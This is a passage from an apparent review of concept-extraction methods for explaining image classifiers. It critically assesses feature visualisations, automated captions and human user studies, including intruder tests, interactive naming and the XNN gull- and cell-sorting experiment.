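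x ← x + η · ∇f(x)

where η sets the size of the step. For an extracted concept, f can measure how strongly the activations point in the concept's direction. Fel and colleagues show such images for CRAFT's concepts next to the top crops.

Without further constraints, the result usually looks like noise, because networks react strongly to fine patterns that mean nothing to people. Researchers shift and rotate the image slightly at random between steps, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. They also penalise images that look unnatural. They can cover more than one meaning by producing several images at once and rewarding differences between them.

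For the imagined concept, the generated image might be a field of red blotches with no bird. Unlike a photograph, it would show the viewer that the eye and the bill don't matter. With luck, one of several varied images would look like berries. But people choose the constraints to make the pictures legible, and a viewer can't tell how much of a curved red shape comes from the network rather than the constraints.

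*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) gives stronger evidence against trusting these images. The researchers first showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its feature visualisations show arbitrary pictures while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. They then looked for a similar mismatch in an unaltered Inception-V1, a 2014 network also known as GoogLeNet.

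They used units of the last layer, where the right answer is known because each unit stands for one class. If a visualisation of "cat" shows what the network looks for in photographs of cats, it should excite roughly the same units on its way through the network. They measured the correlation between the two sets of activations at each layer and rescaled it:

similarity = (r_vis − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

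Here r_vis compares visualisations with photographs of the same class, r_same compares photographs of the same class with one another, and r_diff compares photographs of different classes. For a visualisation of a cat, a score of 1 means it is as similar to cat photographs as they are to each other, and 0 means it is no more similar to them than a photograph of a pizza is. The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

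Some difference in the earliest layers is harmless, since a drawing of a cat also differs in texture from a photograph. The low scores in the middle layers are more worrying, because those layers are supposed to detect parts of objects. The test covered only one method, one network, and units that stand for whole classes, so its results may not apply to simple concepts such as a red patch.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that better images can't fix the problem. Suppose someone knows exactly which images excite a unit most and least. If they guess that its response to a new image lies halfway between the two extremes, they will be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no way of using the two images guarantees a smaller error, or even guarantees correctly telling whether the response will be closer to the maximum or the minimum.

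Very different units can share the same extremes, such as the image that excites them most. One unit might respond to anything red, and another only to red on a bird's head. A goldfinch's forehead could be the most exciting image for both, but only the first would respond to red berries. This argument describes the worst case, and real units may behave more regularly. It also applies to a unit's single most exciting photograph. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always together with photographs.

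### Captions

Choi and Lim caption an SAE entry by showing GPT-4o the images that activate the entry most, with the relevant regions outlined. They intend the captions only for human readers and don't use them to decide which concepts matter for a class, so a bad caption misleads readers without changing those results.

A caption based on a concept's top images can miss other things the concept responds to. If those images show only foreheads, the caption won't mention berries except by chance, even if the concept responds to them too. The caption can also be too specific. The model that writes it was probably trained on many labelled pictures of goldfinches, so it could write "face of a European goldfinch" even though the concept responds just as strongly to any other bird with the same red. A fluent caption leaves readers less room for doubt than a row of photographs, because it sounds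 like a finding.

One way to test a caption is to use it to predict which new images will activate the concept. The test images should include some that are likely to be confused with the concept, such as berries and red-headed woodpeckers. In tests by Gu and colleagues, an AI model did better with example images than with a written description, but people might do better with the description.

### What people could predict from photographs and synthetic images

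Borowski and colleagues compared photographs with feature visualisations. Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a unit of Inception-V1 and nine that weakly excited it, then decided which of two new photographs excited it strongly. The eighteen reference images were ImageNet photographs in one condition and synthetic images in another. The photographs were meant to be a simple baseline, but the ten participants answered correctly 92% of the time with them and 82% with synthetic images. They were also more confident with photographs, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly.

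In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was 91% to 72%. When people saw only one strongly exciting image as a reference, it was 73% to 64%, so showing more examples, including weakly exciting ones, helps a lot. Experts did no better than lay people. Using units that the method's inventors had picked as especially interpretable made no significant difference.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs, because a viewer might match two pictures of finches without working out what the unit responds to. Borowski and colleagues answer that this is the right test because people want to understand how networks treat natural images. That is a fair answer if the goal is prediction, but it leaves open whether people identified the feature or only recognized a similar kind of picture.

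Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues addressed this with a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a grey-looking square covering a different part. They placed one square where it lowered the unit's activation most and the other where it lowered it least. Participants had to pick the copy that excited the unit more. Fifty crowd workers took part in each condition.

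| Reference images | Picking the exciting photograph (10 people) | Picking the harmless square (50 people per condition) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| Synthetic images | 82% | 67% |
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |

Photographs no longer had an advantage, and most of the benefit of having reference images disappeared. Always choosing the copy whose main object was less covered would have scored about 63%. A mixture of photographs and synthetic images did no better, and neither did photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch, which is close to showing a heatmap with each example. Two of the researchers scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers.

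Together, the two tasks suggest that people can often recognise another image that excites a unit without knowing which part of it matters. With the red forehead, for example, they would pick the second goldfinch but be unsure whether covering the bill would change anything. However, the squares had a fixed size and may have covered only part of the relevant feature. Results also varied a lot between units, and one that apparently responded to yellow and black was fairly easy.

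These experiments used one network from 2014. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel repeated the first task with nine networks and more than 1,900 crowd workers, who gave over 130,000 responses. People were right about 80% of the time with photographs. Synthetic images helped them less for every network where the two could be compared. More accurate networks were not easier to understand. People did slightly worse with the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than with Inception-V1.

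The 80% figure also depends on an easy choice between photographs at the two extremes of a unit's range. When Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used less extreme photographs, performance dropped sharply. Most photographs that people see fall between those extremes. Participants in all three studies judged single units, which often mix several meanings. Extracted concepts may be easier to predict if the extraction has separated those meanings.

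## Do people recognise the extracted concepts?

A person studying an extracted concept usually sees a row of image crops and has to work out what they have in common. If the crops show a red forehead, a grey wing and a patch of sky, the person will learn little, even if the network relies heavily on the concept. Researchers can check in several ways whether people see a single pattern in such a row.

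### What the tests ask

In an intruder test, participants see a few images, all but one from the same concept, and pick the one that doesn't belong. With six images, guessing is right 17% of the time. In a matching test, participants see one example and several groups of images, and pick the group the example belongs to. Guessing is right 20% of the time with five groups and 33% with three. In a naming test, people describe a concept in a word or two, and researchers measure how similar the descriptions are. Even when people agree, they may all be making the same mistake. Clarity ratings, such as those volunteers gave FaCT's concepts, record only an impression.

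The difficulty of an intruder test depends on the intruder. If five crops show goldfinch heads and the sixth shows a tyre, anyone can pick out the tyre without noticing the goldfinches' red foreheads, but if the sixth shows the head of a plain brown finch, the viewer at least has to compare the markings. Fel and colleagues took each intruder from another concept of the same class, so their 73 participants couldn't simply look for a different kind of object.

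People can also find the intruder for the wrong reason. In a sample question from *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, the intruder is the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. One viewer might conclude that the concept excludes birds, and another that it excludes black animals. Both would answer correctly but disagree about whether a black dog fits the concept. A correct answer shows that the other images look alike to people in some way, but the network may use a different similarity.

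### Near-perfect scores for ACE

Ghorbani and colleagues gave 30 people an intruder test with six images per question. Fifteen questions used ACE's concepts and 15 used concepts that people had labelled by hand for Network Dissection. Participants got 99% right with ACE's concepts and 97% with the hand-labelled ones.

These scores are too high to distinguish a good concept from an excellent one. ACE had also already discarded the segments far from each cluster's centre, which are the most likely to confuse people, so the result applies only to the segments that remain, not to everything the network groups together.

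In another test, 30 people saw four segments from one concept next to four random segments from the same class, and chose the set that made more sense. They picked the concept 95.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They then described it in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and the two most common words covered 77% of the answers. For one concept, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". Both groups evidently saw the same thing but disagreed about how much of it belonged to the concept. Such a disagreement is serious for someone learning to tell birds apart, because "head" and "red forehead" lead a learner to look for different things.

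### Concepts trained into the model

*Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* introduces LCBM, a model that learns its concepts while it learns to classify, so they aren't extracted from a finished network. Nobody labels the concepts, so people still have to work out what they mean, as they do with extracted concepts. Seventy-two participants each answered 18 questions, half about LCBM and half about an earlier model, BotCL. They tried to find the one image in a group of five that didn't belong, chose an image to complete a set, and named concepts.

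LCBM did better on all three tasks. Its advantage in accuracy was up to 25% for finding intruders and up to 64% for completing sets. The names people gave its concepts were also more alike, by up to 0.35 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1.

Some of these concepts may be easy to recognise because they are almost the same as the classes. When LCBM learned 15 concepts for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, one concept consisted of horses and another of trucks. People can easily spot an intruder among horses, but a horse concept doesn't explain why the network classified an image as a horse. XNN had to be designed to prevent a similar solution, in which an x-feature copies the logit and would still do well on an intruder test.

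### Cleaner pieces from a segmentation model

MCD, the method that represents concepts as subspaces, produces coarse heatmaps that follow the network's grid instead of the edges of objects. *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025) introduces HU-MCD, a version meant to make its concepts clearer. HU-MCD starts with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network that outlines the objects and parts in a photograph. It uses SAM's finest division and ignores pieces that cover less than 1% of the image.

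Each piece then goes through the classifier without the rest of the photograph. HU-MCD sends a mask through the network alongside the picture and, after the first layer, discards values that depend only on the hidden area, whereas ACE fills the surroundings with grey. The first layer still receives a narrow band around the piece, because blurring the edge there could erase the shape of a tyre, for example. HU-MCD groups the resulting activations with MCD's clustering method and sets the number of groups to the average number of pieces per photograph.

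A study with 41 participants compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD on ten ImageNet classes. Participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and five groups of examples, all from the same class, and decided which group the concept matched. They could choose up to three groups or none. They also marked which groups they recognised and named those in one or two words.

| Result | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
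|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.2% | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| Concepts marked as recognisable | 67.1% | 45.7% | 50.3% |
| Recognisable and given a distinct name | 61.0% | 37.8% | 38.4% |
| Similarity of names for the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of names for different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

People recognised about half of MCD's concepts, but they often couldn't tell which one matched the photograph because several concepts in a class looked much the same. The names they gave to different concepts were almost as similar as the names they gave to a single concept. If three concepts all looked like "gull's head", a viewer could recognise each and still not know which one mattered.

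HU-MCD's lead is large, though each person answered only five questions per method, and Grobrügge and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 20%. They also made MCD produce at least five concepts for every class, which may have added near-duplicates. HU-MCD showed neatly outlined objects while MCD showed blocky regions, so part of the lead may come from better pictures of similar concepts.

SAM also reintroduces human judgement, because it learned from outlines that people had drawn and so tends to divide a photograph where a person would. Grobrügge and colleagues credit this for the clearer concepts, but it also means that the pieces reflect people's idea of an object before the classifier has processed them. This works well for wheels and windows, but a pattern that crosses those outlines would be harder to find. The 1% limit could also remove the marks that matter for look-alike birds.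 In a 224 × 224 pixel image, it excludes any piece smaller than about 22 × 22 pixels, which could include the spot on a gull's bill. Grobrügge and colleagues leave fine-grained classes to future work.

The gain in clarity doesn't seem to have reduced faithfulness. In deletion and insertion tests on 500 photographs, HU-MCD ranked the concepts better than ACE and at least about as well as MCD.

### Crops that follow the activations

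Bianchi, Campi and colleagues, in *Activation-Based Concept Extraction for Explainability in Image Classification*, take the opposite approach and use the classifier's activations to choose where to cut. Their method, Activation-Based Concepts (ABC), starts from the maps that show where each unit of a layer is active in a photograph. It combines similar maps until three to eight remain, then crops the photograph around the most active area of each. A crop can be a rectangle of any proportions, and the network processes it without changing them, so a tall object isn't squashed into a square.

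ABC applies NMF to the crops, as CRAFT does, but chooses the number of concepts automatically. It tries every number in a range, here 7 to 20, and for each concept measures how similar the activations of the 50 strongest crops are. It keeps the number with the highest average similarity. It then drops concepts with a similarity below 0.5 and merges pairs whose directions have a similarity above 0.85. This left 4 to 12 concepts per class.

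In the user study, 216 people, mostly university students, answered 20 questions about ABC's concepts and 20 about CRAFT's. Each question showed an example and three groups of five images. A correct choice earned one point, and choosing two groups earned half a point if one of them was right. Random guessing would score one third on average, whether a participant chose one group or two. Participants scored 94.9% with ABC and 69.3% with CRAFT. The 142 machine-learning experts did no better than the rest, so recognising a concept apparently doesn't require knowing how the network works.

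Individual scores varied far more for CRAFT, with a spread of 28 points around the average compared with 9 for ABC. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that CRAFT's random crops contain more confusing images, and that its default of ten concepts per class produces concepts that overlap.

ABC's last two steps nearly guarantee a good score on this test. Matching questions are hard when a group is jumbled or when two groups look alike, and ABC removes jumbled concepts and merges similar ones. This is useful for a display, but the network may still use whatever ABC removed. For the class "volcano", ABC removed a concept that Bianchi and colleagues found difficult to interpret. If that concept affects the volcano score, the explanation is now clearer but covers less of the decision. When Bianchi and colleagues covered the regions of the remaining concepts in the photographs, the class score fell about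 as it did with CRAFT's concepts, and the top concept produced a larger drop. This shows that the concepts ABC keeps matter, but it doesn't rule out that the discarded ones matter too.

The scores are easier to compare after adjusting for guessing:

adjusted score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

A score of 0 means guessing and 1 means no mistakes.

| Task | Method | Chance | Accuracy | Adjusted score |
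|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder among six images | ACE | 17% | 99% | 0.99 |
| Five groups from one class | HU-MCD | 20% | 70% | 0.63 |
| Five groups from one class | ACE | 20% | 43% | 0.29 |
| Five groups from one class | MCD | 20% | 31% | 0.14 |
| Three groups | ABC | 33% | 95% | 0.92 |
| Three groups | CRAFT | 33% | 69% | 0.54 |

ACE's recognition score was almost perfect in one study and not far above guessing in another. The two studies used different networks and ways of choosing examples, so the difference can't be due to the task alone, but one recognition score is little evidence about a method in general. In all three studies, the inventors of the highest-scoring method also ran the test. An independent comparison of all these methods, using one task and the same kind of pictures, would be useful.

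### Letting people form their own groups

These tests check whether people can see the groups that an algorithm found. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues instead let people form the groups, in a procedure they call interactive naming. Five annotators worked through XNN's heatmaps for 12 bird species, 1,502 maps on 691 photographs. They saw all the maps for a species together, not sorted by x-feature. They could group the maps, move them around, merge and name groups, and leave out maps that made no sense.

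For most species, the annotators left roughly 20–40% of the maps unnamed. They largely agreed on which ones, since most maps got a name from all five people or from nobody. Some of the unnamed maps highlighted the edge of the photograph or an unclear piece of background. Others made sense on their own but had too few similar maps to form a group. Most photographs had at least one named map, but most annotators could name every important map in fewer than half of the photographs. The named map often dominated the score, so even a partial explanation could cover much of the decision.

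Hamidi-Haines and colleagues compared two annotators by matching one's groups with the other's. Suppose one person puts 30 maps in a group called "wing", while another divides the same maps into "open wing", with 20, and "body", with 10. Under the strict method, each group can match only one other, so "wing" is matched with "open wing" and the two people agree on 20 of the 30 maps. Under the lenient method, a group can match several smaller ones, so they agree on all 30. Average agreement was 78% by the strict method and 91% by the lenient one. The strict average ranged from 69% for the mallard and the common tern to 96% for the red-winged blackbird.

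These figures cover only the maps that both annotators named, which were about 79% of those that either named. Multiplying the averages suggests that about 62% of the maps named by either annotator were put into matching groups. Chance also inflates the agreement when one group is very large, because two people who each put nearly every map into one group will agree on most maps, whatever they think the group shows. For example, one annotator explained 88% of the photographs of the black-capped vireo with the single word "eye".

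They agreed less about the names. Under strict matching, the names meant the same thing for only 57% of the maps. This rose to 98% when one name could include the other, as with "wing" and "wing and eye". That standard is generous, since a learner who looks only at the wing would miss half of the second description. A few names, such as "multiple parts captured", were hard to match with anything.

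### Do the groups match single x-features?

Ideally, the groups a person forms would match the x-features one to one. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues measured this with purity. For each group, they counted the maps from its most common x-feature. They then added these counts and divided by the total number of named maps. For example, a "wing" group with 20 maps from one x-feature and 10 from another adds 20 to the sum and 30 to the total.

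About two thirds of the named maps came from the main x-feature of their group. Conversely, only a little over half of the named maps belonged to the main group of their x-feature. So people tended to divide an x-feature among several concepts, and also combined maps from different x-features into one concept. This fits XNN's tendency to merge features, such as the downy woodpecker's red spot and stripes. A single name for a whole x-feature would be wrong for nearly half of its named maps.

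Chance can also inflate the species averages. The northern fulmar had the highest purity from group to x-feature, at 0.90, but its photographs needed only 1.2 x-features on average. When nearly all the maps come from one x-feature, even a random group would have high purity. The common tern, with 2.8 x-features per photograph, scored 0.59. Its purity from x-feature to group was 0.37, the lowest of the 12 species.

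Explanations can use people's groups instead of the x-features, even when the two match imperfectly. With one annotator's names, "throat" and "forehead" together were the explanation for 65% of the green jay photographs. This kind of summary quickly shows what the classifier usually relies on and which photographs are exceptions. But the names depend on the annotator, and grouping the maps takes time. *User-guided global explanations for deep image recognition* (Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues, 2021) developed the approach further and studied it on two recognition tasks, where participants again formed a small number of concepts and agreed substantially about them.

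The bird study had five annotators, too few to show how people in general would group the maps. It still gives better evidence about recognition than a multiple-choice test, because the annotators could say that a map meant nothing to them, and often did.

### How many concepts can people use?

An explanation can consist of clear concepts and still be too long. Ramaswamy and colleagues give an example in which 37 labelled concepts explain why a classifier called a room a bedroom. The bed adds 4.2 to the score, the sky adds 1.3, a coffee table subtracts 1.5, and the list continues down to a flower, which subtracts 0.1. A reader would have to check the photograph for all 37 concepts.

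Ramaswamy and colleagues tested explanations of different lengths on 125 crowd workers. The share of concepts that people recognised per image fell from about 72% with 8 concepts to about 57% with 32. Most participants wanted no more than 32 concepts, and the researchers treat this number as an upper limit. Recognition was already much worse at 32, so a useful explanation probably needs to be a good deal shorter. Individual results varied by about 25 points on either side of the average, so some people coped well with 32 concepts and others struggled with 8.

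The participants already knew what a bed or a lamp looks like. With extracted concepts, a viewer first has to learn each one from pictures and then remember it, so the limit is likely to be lower. But a heatmap shows where a concept is in the photograph, so the viewer doesn't have to search for it. Because these effects work in opposite directions, the figure of 32 can't be transferred directly. XNN's seven x-features for the four gulls are well below 32, but ten NMF concepts for each gull would make 40.

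Extracting concepts from the network also mostly avoids another problem with labelled concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that many labelled concepts are harder for a network to learn than the class they are supposed to explain. For one classifier, the explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom". It is therefore doubtful that the network recognises a bathroom by first detecting these objects. An extraction method finds concepts in the network's own activations, so it doesn't have to assume that the network has learned a list chosen by someone else. This doesn't establish whether people can learn the extracted concepts.

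Limiting the number of concepts can also hide complexity instead of reducing it. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, LCBM reached 57.8% accuracy with only 30 concepts, compared with 57.6% for an ordinary network and 43.1% for the best of the other concept-based models. But each LCBM concept carries a vector of 128 numbers, which the model uses to set the concept's weight separately for each image. The same concept can therefore count for a class in one photograph and against it in another, and the classifier can use 3,840 numbers when a person sees only 30 concepts. Even so, LCBM was less accurate than the ordinary network on the bird photographs in CUB, where it used 112 concepts and classified 60.5% correctly, against 68.0%.

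### Are these the concepts that experts use?

People can recognise a concept at once and still find it an odd reason for the network's decision. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. They checked 50 training photographs and saw a jersey in 48. A person who learned about basketball from this concept would learn that the photographs usually show jerseys, but little about the game.

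The network may also use a familiar concept differently from how an expert would. When Ghorbani and colleagues placed segments from a class's four most important concepts at random on a blank image, the network still recognised the class in more than 80% of these images for 20 of the 100 classes they studied. For example, a patch of zebra skin was enough for the network to recognise a zebra. A zoologist would also use the stripes to identify a zebra, but would expect to see them on an animal.

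For birds, researchers can compare concepts with attributes that people have already annotated. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* pairs LCBM's concepts with CUB's attributes for the best overall match and scores the pairs with F1, which is 1 only if a concept is present in every photograph with the attribute and in no others. LCBM scored 0.55 and the other models between 0.28 and 0.45, so even the best match leaves many errors. A low score doesn't prove that a concept is bad, since the concept might be a real difference that the attribute list lacks. CUB's labels are also noisy, and they come from crowd workers rather than ornithologists.

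Field marks, the features birdwatchers use to identify a species, are closer to what a learner needs. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared DCNE's ten maps per image with field marks that experts had outlined on 300 photographs of five bird species. Overlap shows that a map and an expert mark the same place, but a map that covers the bill could still reflect its colour, length or curve. The comparison involved no learners, so it can't show whether a beginner who saw the ten maps would notice the right feature.

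## Do extracted concepts help novices sort look-alike images?

Qi and colleagues tested whether XNN's concepts help beginners by having 30 people sort photographs of gulls and microscope images of cancer cells, with and without XNN's heatmaps. The heatmaps helped a lot with the gulls but hardly at all with the cells. The gull result is encouraging, but the experiment can't show whether people learned anything about gulls.

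### The sorting task

The gulls were California, Herring, Slaty-backed and Western gulls from CUB. The cells were four types of breast cancer cell that differ in the shape of their edges, for example whether they have small round bulges (blebs) or thin sheets (lamellipodia). Each dataset had 200 images, 50 of each type. Qi and colleagues trained a separate XNN with seven x-features for each dataset.

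Participants sorted unlabeled images, ten at a time, into groups that seemed to belong together. In one stage, they saw only the images. In another, they also saw one heatmap per image for the network's output, and Qi and colleagues told them that an AI agent used these heatmaps to tell the images apart. In the XNN stage, each image had seven heatmaps, one per x-feature, and participants were told that the agent combined them. They could switch the heatmaps on and off, or select several images and compare all their heatmaps side by side. ExcitationBP produced both kinds of heatmap, so the drawing method doesn't explain any difference between them.

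Everyone sorted one batch of gulls and one batch of cells per stage, six batches in all. Qi and colleagues picked each batch from five sets of ten images they had drawn at random in advance, so the gull results come from about 50 photographs. In a complementary study, fourteen other people sorted first without help and then with a single heatmap from another method, DeepLIFT.

About three quarters of the 30 main participants were aged 18 to 30, and the same share had never taken a course in AI. The published statistics don't cover experience with birds, but several participants said the gulls looked too similar to tell apart.

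### Purity and the results

Qi and colleagues scored the groups by purity, the measure that Hamidi-Haines and colleagues used for named heatmaps. *Evaluation of clustering*, part of a textbook that Cambridge University Press published in 2008, gives the formula as

purity = (1/N) Σₖ maxⱼ |ωₖ ∩ cⱼ|

Here N is the number of images, ωₖ is the set of images in group k, and cⱼ is the set of images in class j. Purity is the share of images that belong to the most common class in their group. The study used the network's prediction for each image as its class.

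Suppose someone sorts ten gull photographs into four groups. The first contains three photographs that the network classified as Western Gulls. The second contains two Herring Gulls and one California Gull, the third two Slaty-backed Gulls, and the fourth one California Gull and one Herring Gull. The most common species in each group accounts for 3, 2, 2 and 1 photographs, so the purity is 8/10, or 80%.

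Purity is a generous measure for such small batches. Every group has at least one image from its most common class, so ten images sorted into four groups can't score below 40%. Two groups may also count towards the same species, so someone who splits the Western Gulls into two groups isn't penalized. The textbook warns that purity is easy to raise by making more groups and reaches 100% if every item has its own group.

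| Explanation | People | Gulls | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 30 | 56% | 75% |
| One heatmap (ExcitationBP) | 30 | 62% | 69.6% |
| One heatmap (DeepLIFT) | 14 | 57.8% | 69.2% |
| Seven heatmaps (XNN) | 30 | 72% | 79% |

People did significantly better with XNN than with a single heatmap on both datasets. Qi and colleagues also call the gain over no heatmap significant for the gulls, but not for the cells. The gain on the cells was four points, or less than half an image per batch. People sorted the cells slightly worse with a single heatmap than with none.

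### How well would guessing do?

Qi and colleagues don't report what score random sorting would get, which is much higher than the 25% one might expect with four species. This report's estimate, given below, assumes that people made two groups of three images and two groups of two without looking at the images, and that each image was equally likely to belong to any of the four predicted classes, independently of the others.

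Three images can have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of classes. All three match in 4 of them, exactly two match in 36, and none match in 24. The average count for a group of three is therefore

(4 × 3 + 36 × 2 + 24 × 1) / 64 ≈ 1.69

Two images match a quarter of the time, so the average count for a group of two is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25. The four groups total 2 × 1.69 + 2 × 1.25 ≈ 5.9 out of 10, a purity of about 59%.

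The chance level depends on the assumptions. If every batch contained the four classes as evenly as possible, with three images from two of them and two from the others, guessing would score about 54%. If there were five groups of two, with classes drawn at random as before, guessing would score 62.5%. The 56% score without heatmaps is close to chance on any of these assumptions, and the 62% score with a single heatmap isn't far above it, but XNN's 72% is clearly higher.

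The XNN score also looks more modest after allowing for chance. With the same adjustment for guessing as in the recognition tests, and chance at 59%, people scored about 0.32 on the gulls with XNN. They scored 0.39 on the cells without help, so the gulls remained harder even with seven heatmaps.

In *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers*, the Oregon State group describes the gull result as a 28% improvement. This is the relative increase from 56% to 72%, and the actual gain is 16 percentage points. A relative increase doesn't mean much when the starting point is close to guessing. (The retrospective also mentions five types of gull, but the original paper names four.)

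### Confidence and preference

After each stage, participants rated their confidence that they had grouped all the images correctly, on a seven-step scale from "Zero" to "100%". For the cells, they were slightly more confident with XNN than with a single heatmap, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.083). For the gulls, both kinds of heatmap raised confidence, with no noticeable difference between them.

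Qi and colleagues conclude that people's confidence was in line with their results. That seems too favourable in the case of the gulls, because a single heatmap barely improved people's sorting but made them about as confident as XNN did. The retrospective is more sceptical. It reports that, in the group's studies, simple heatmaps often increased people's trust without improving their predictions of the network's output, and sometimes made those predictions worse.

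At the end, participants rated the two "AI agents" that had helped them. They rated XNN significantly higher (p = 0.0049), so in this study their preference agreed with their scores.

### Did people learn about gulls?

Qi and colleagues attribute the gain on the gulls to XNN highlighting the exact features that separate the birds. This is plausible, but they don't report which features people used, and purity can rise for other reasons.

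Scoring people against the network's predictions penalises them for correctly identifying a bird that the network got wrong. This makes sense for testing whether people understand the network, and the retrospective argues that an explanation should mainly help people predict what a network will do. But it doesn't suit the claim that people learned to recognise gulls.

This choice may not have mattered much. The network classified about 88% of the photographs correctly across 30 randomly chosen CUB species, although it may have done worse on these gulls. Each misclassified image can change the purity of a batch by at most 10 points, and often by less. But when the network is mostly right, we can't tell from the scores whether people understood the network or just the birds. The retrospective suggests testing people on several networks of different accuracy, because someone who only knows the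 birds would predict the weaker networks badly.

A more serious problem is that people could have grouped the images by the contributions printed above XNN's heatmaps, in red if positive and blue if negative. For example, if the first three numbers were 0.6, 0.1 and −0.2 for one photograph, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 for a second, and −0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 for a third, anyone could group the first two together without looking at the birds. Since XNN's contributions add up to a close estimate of the network's score, groups based on similar numbers would tend to match the network's predictions, and Qi and colleagues scored people's groups against those predictions.

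The paper doesn't discuss this possibility. The comments it quotes are about how similar the images looked and don't mention the numbers, but participants had been asked how difficult the task was. An average of 72% also suggests that few people found a reliable shortcut in the numbers. However, comparing seven numbers across ten photographs is hard, and a partial shortcut could still have raised the average. Qi and colleagues describe these numbers only for the XNN stage. If the single heatmaps had no numbers, comparing the two stages can't separate the effect of the numbers from that of the extra heatmaps.

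Practice could also have helped, because people had already sorted one batch of gulls before they saw any heatmaps. Qi and colleagues put the stage without heatmaps first in their example order and don't list it among the things they randomised. However, the order of the XNN and single-heatmap stages was random, so practice should have helped both about equally and doesn't easily explain the ten-point gap between them. The complementary study is further evidence against that explanation, because its participants also sorted a batch without help first and still scored only 57.8% on the gulls with DeepLIFT.

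The most important gap is that nobody sorted gulls without heatmaps after using XNN, so the higher score shows only that people can use the display while it is in front of them. Participants never saw the species names, so they couldn't have learned which group was the Western Gull. Each batch of ten also contained only two or three birds of each species on average.

Qi and colleagues alternated between gulls and cells to make it harder for people to memorise earlier heatmaps. That made sense for comparing displays, but it worked against lasting learning. Their data might still help show whether XNN taught people something about gulls that they could use later. If it did, people who saw XNN first should have done better with the single heatmaps than people who saw the single heatmaps first, but the published results combine both orders.

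### Why the gulls and not the cells?

According to Qi and colleagues, XNN hardly helped with the cells because people could already tell them apart. One participant remarked that some cells had obvious outgrowths. The retrospective adds that people did almost as well as the networks after a brief learning period, and concludes that explanations improve human performance only when a task is hard enough.

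This explanation fits the scores without heatmaps, but it is incomplete. At 75% purity, a quarter of the cell images didn't match the most common class in their group, so the sorting could still have improved. The study also had only two datasets, which differed in many ways besides difficulty.

XNN's concepts may be harder to see in cells. A heatmap can mark a gull's bill or wing, which most people recognize, but a highlighted stretch of cell edge may mean little to someone who has never studied cells. ExcitationBP's tendency to follow strong edges could make this worse. A cell's outline is both its strongest edge and the feature that separates the types, so the heatmap might mark much the same region for every type. The automatic measures of overlap and faithfulness covered birds and rooms but not cells, so it isn't clear how good the cell concepts were.

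The printed numbers could also explain part of the pattern. They appeared with both datasets, and someone who sorted by them would score about the same on gulls and cells, however hard the images were. The two scores were only 7 points apart with XNN, compared with 19 without heatmaps. But a display that helped people with hard images would also narrow the gap, so the smaller gap doesn't show that people sorted by the numbers.

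A better experiment would vary the difficulty and the display separately. Researchers could run a pilot to find cell images that people sort as badly as the gulls. They could then test XNN on both, with and without the numbers. The three explanations predict different results:

| Main reason for the gain on gulls | Hard cells, with numbers | Gulls, without numbers |
|---|---|---|
| XNN helps whenever a task is hard | Large gain | Large gain |
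| XNN's concepts are visible in gulls but not in cells | Little gain beyond what the numbers give | Large gain |
| People sort by the numbers | Large gain | Little gain |

Another group should see the numbers without the heatmaps, to measure how much the numbers alone help. A further group should see seven heatmaps taken from other images, a control similar to Colin and colleagues' unrelated heatmaps. Each person would need to sort more than ten images per condition, because with only ten, one misplaced image can change the score by 10 points. Scoring how people sorted the images against both the true species and the network's predictions would show which of these they had learned, provided the batches included enough of the network's mistakes.

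### Similar studies since

No replication of the gull experiment seems to have appeared. The retrospective argues for larger follow-ups, comparing small user studies to early drug trials, which often succeed before a larger trial fails. It says that computer science unfortunately gives researchers little reason to repeat a study of an existing method, especially if the result is negative. It also warns that testing only a few categories can raise suspicions of cherry-picking.

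Later experiments on look-alike species have mostly used labelled concepts. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), participants decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed, using visual cues such as breast colour. They were more accurate with support from a concept bottleneck model than with no support, but seeing only the model's predicted label did not improve their accuracy. This makes it less likely that the concept model helped simply by revealing its answer.

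People in this study could also correct the model's concept values, and they were more accurate on trials where they did so at least once. That doesn't prove the corrections helped, because people may have made them mainly when they could see the bird well.

In *CoProNN*, Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024) chose five species of wild bee that people often confuse. An entomologist supplied the concepts that separate them, such as "fuzzy orange" and "smooth shiny dark brown". One group saw the network's predictions, and the other saw the same predictions with a concept explanation. The researchers excluded people who classified fewer than four of their ten images correctly, which left 41 participants in the first group and 34 in the second.

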